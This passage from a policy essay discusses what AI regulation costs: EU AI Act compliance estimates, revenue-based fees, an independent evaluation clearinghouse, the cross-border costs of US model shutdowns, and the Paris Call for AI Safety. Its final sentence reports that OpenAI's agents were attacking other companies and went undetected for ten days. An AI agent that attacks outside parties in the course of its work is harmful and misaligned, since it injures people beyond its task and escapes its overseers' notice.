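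Most other figures concern the EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, used the study to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had misread their numbers, partly because most AI systems would not count as high-risk. These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a frontier developer.

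Fixed costs favour large firms here, as they do in licensing. A yearly bill of $10 million is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and 2% for one with $500 million. Revenue thresholds spare the smallest firms. The Great American AI Act draft would have exempted developers with revenue under $50 million and kept the heavier duties for those above $500 million. But a threshold doesn't help a company that has just crossed it, and that company is the most likely to challenge the leaders.

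Charging developers in proportion to revenue would solve much of this problem. American drugmakers already pay the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million for each major application, and these fees fund a large part of its drug reviews. An agency that depends on such fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, so Congress should set the fee by formula and prevent companies from withholding it. The same approach could help keep private verifiers independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, an evaluator would not get more business by being lenient.

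### Costs that cross borders

People abroad bear some of the cost of American decisions. The June order cut off foreign customers who had no vote in the United States and little chance of appeal. In the earlier example, a worldwide shutdown cost users $20 million a day. If users abroad bore three-fifths of that cost, officials who counted only Americans would put it at $8 million a day and would order shutdowns too readily.

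The United States can cut off users of the leading closed models everywhere, because those models belong to American companies. Other governments lack this power. The European Commission, for example, can remove a model only from the EU market. Other countries also cannot treat CAISI as a neutral source of advice, because NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

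AISI's work shows that a country can learn a lot about foreign models by testing them itself, but only while the developers cooperate. Governments could also ask Washington to agree to a notice period before it withdraws a model from allied hospitals and utilities, except in emergencies. Finland and Norway started a broader effort by proposing an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that 20 other countries have signed and that the EU supports the idea, despite American opposition to international regulation.

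Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could decide that testing was not appropriate for its next model, and two signers could reach opposite conclusions about the same danger.

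Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. The Call therefore does not stop Washington from issuing another order like the one in June. The shared alerts could help countries that now learn of incidents from the news, but a developer can only report what it has noticed. In July, OpenAI took ten days to discover that its agents were attacking other companies.
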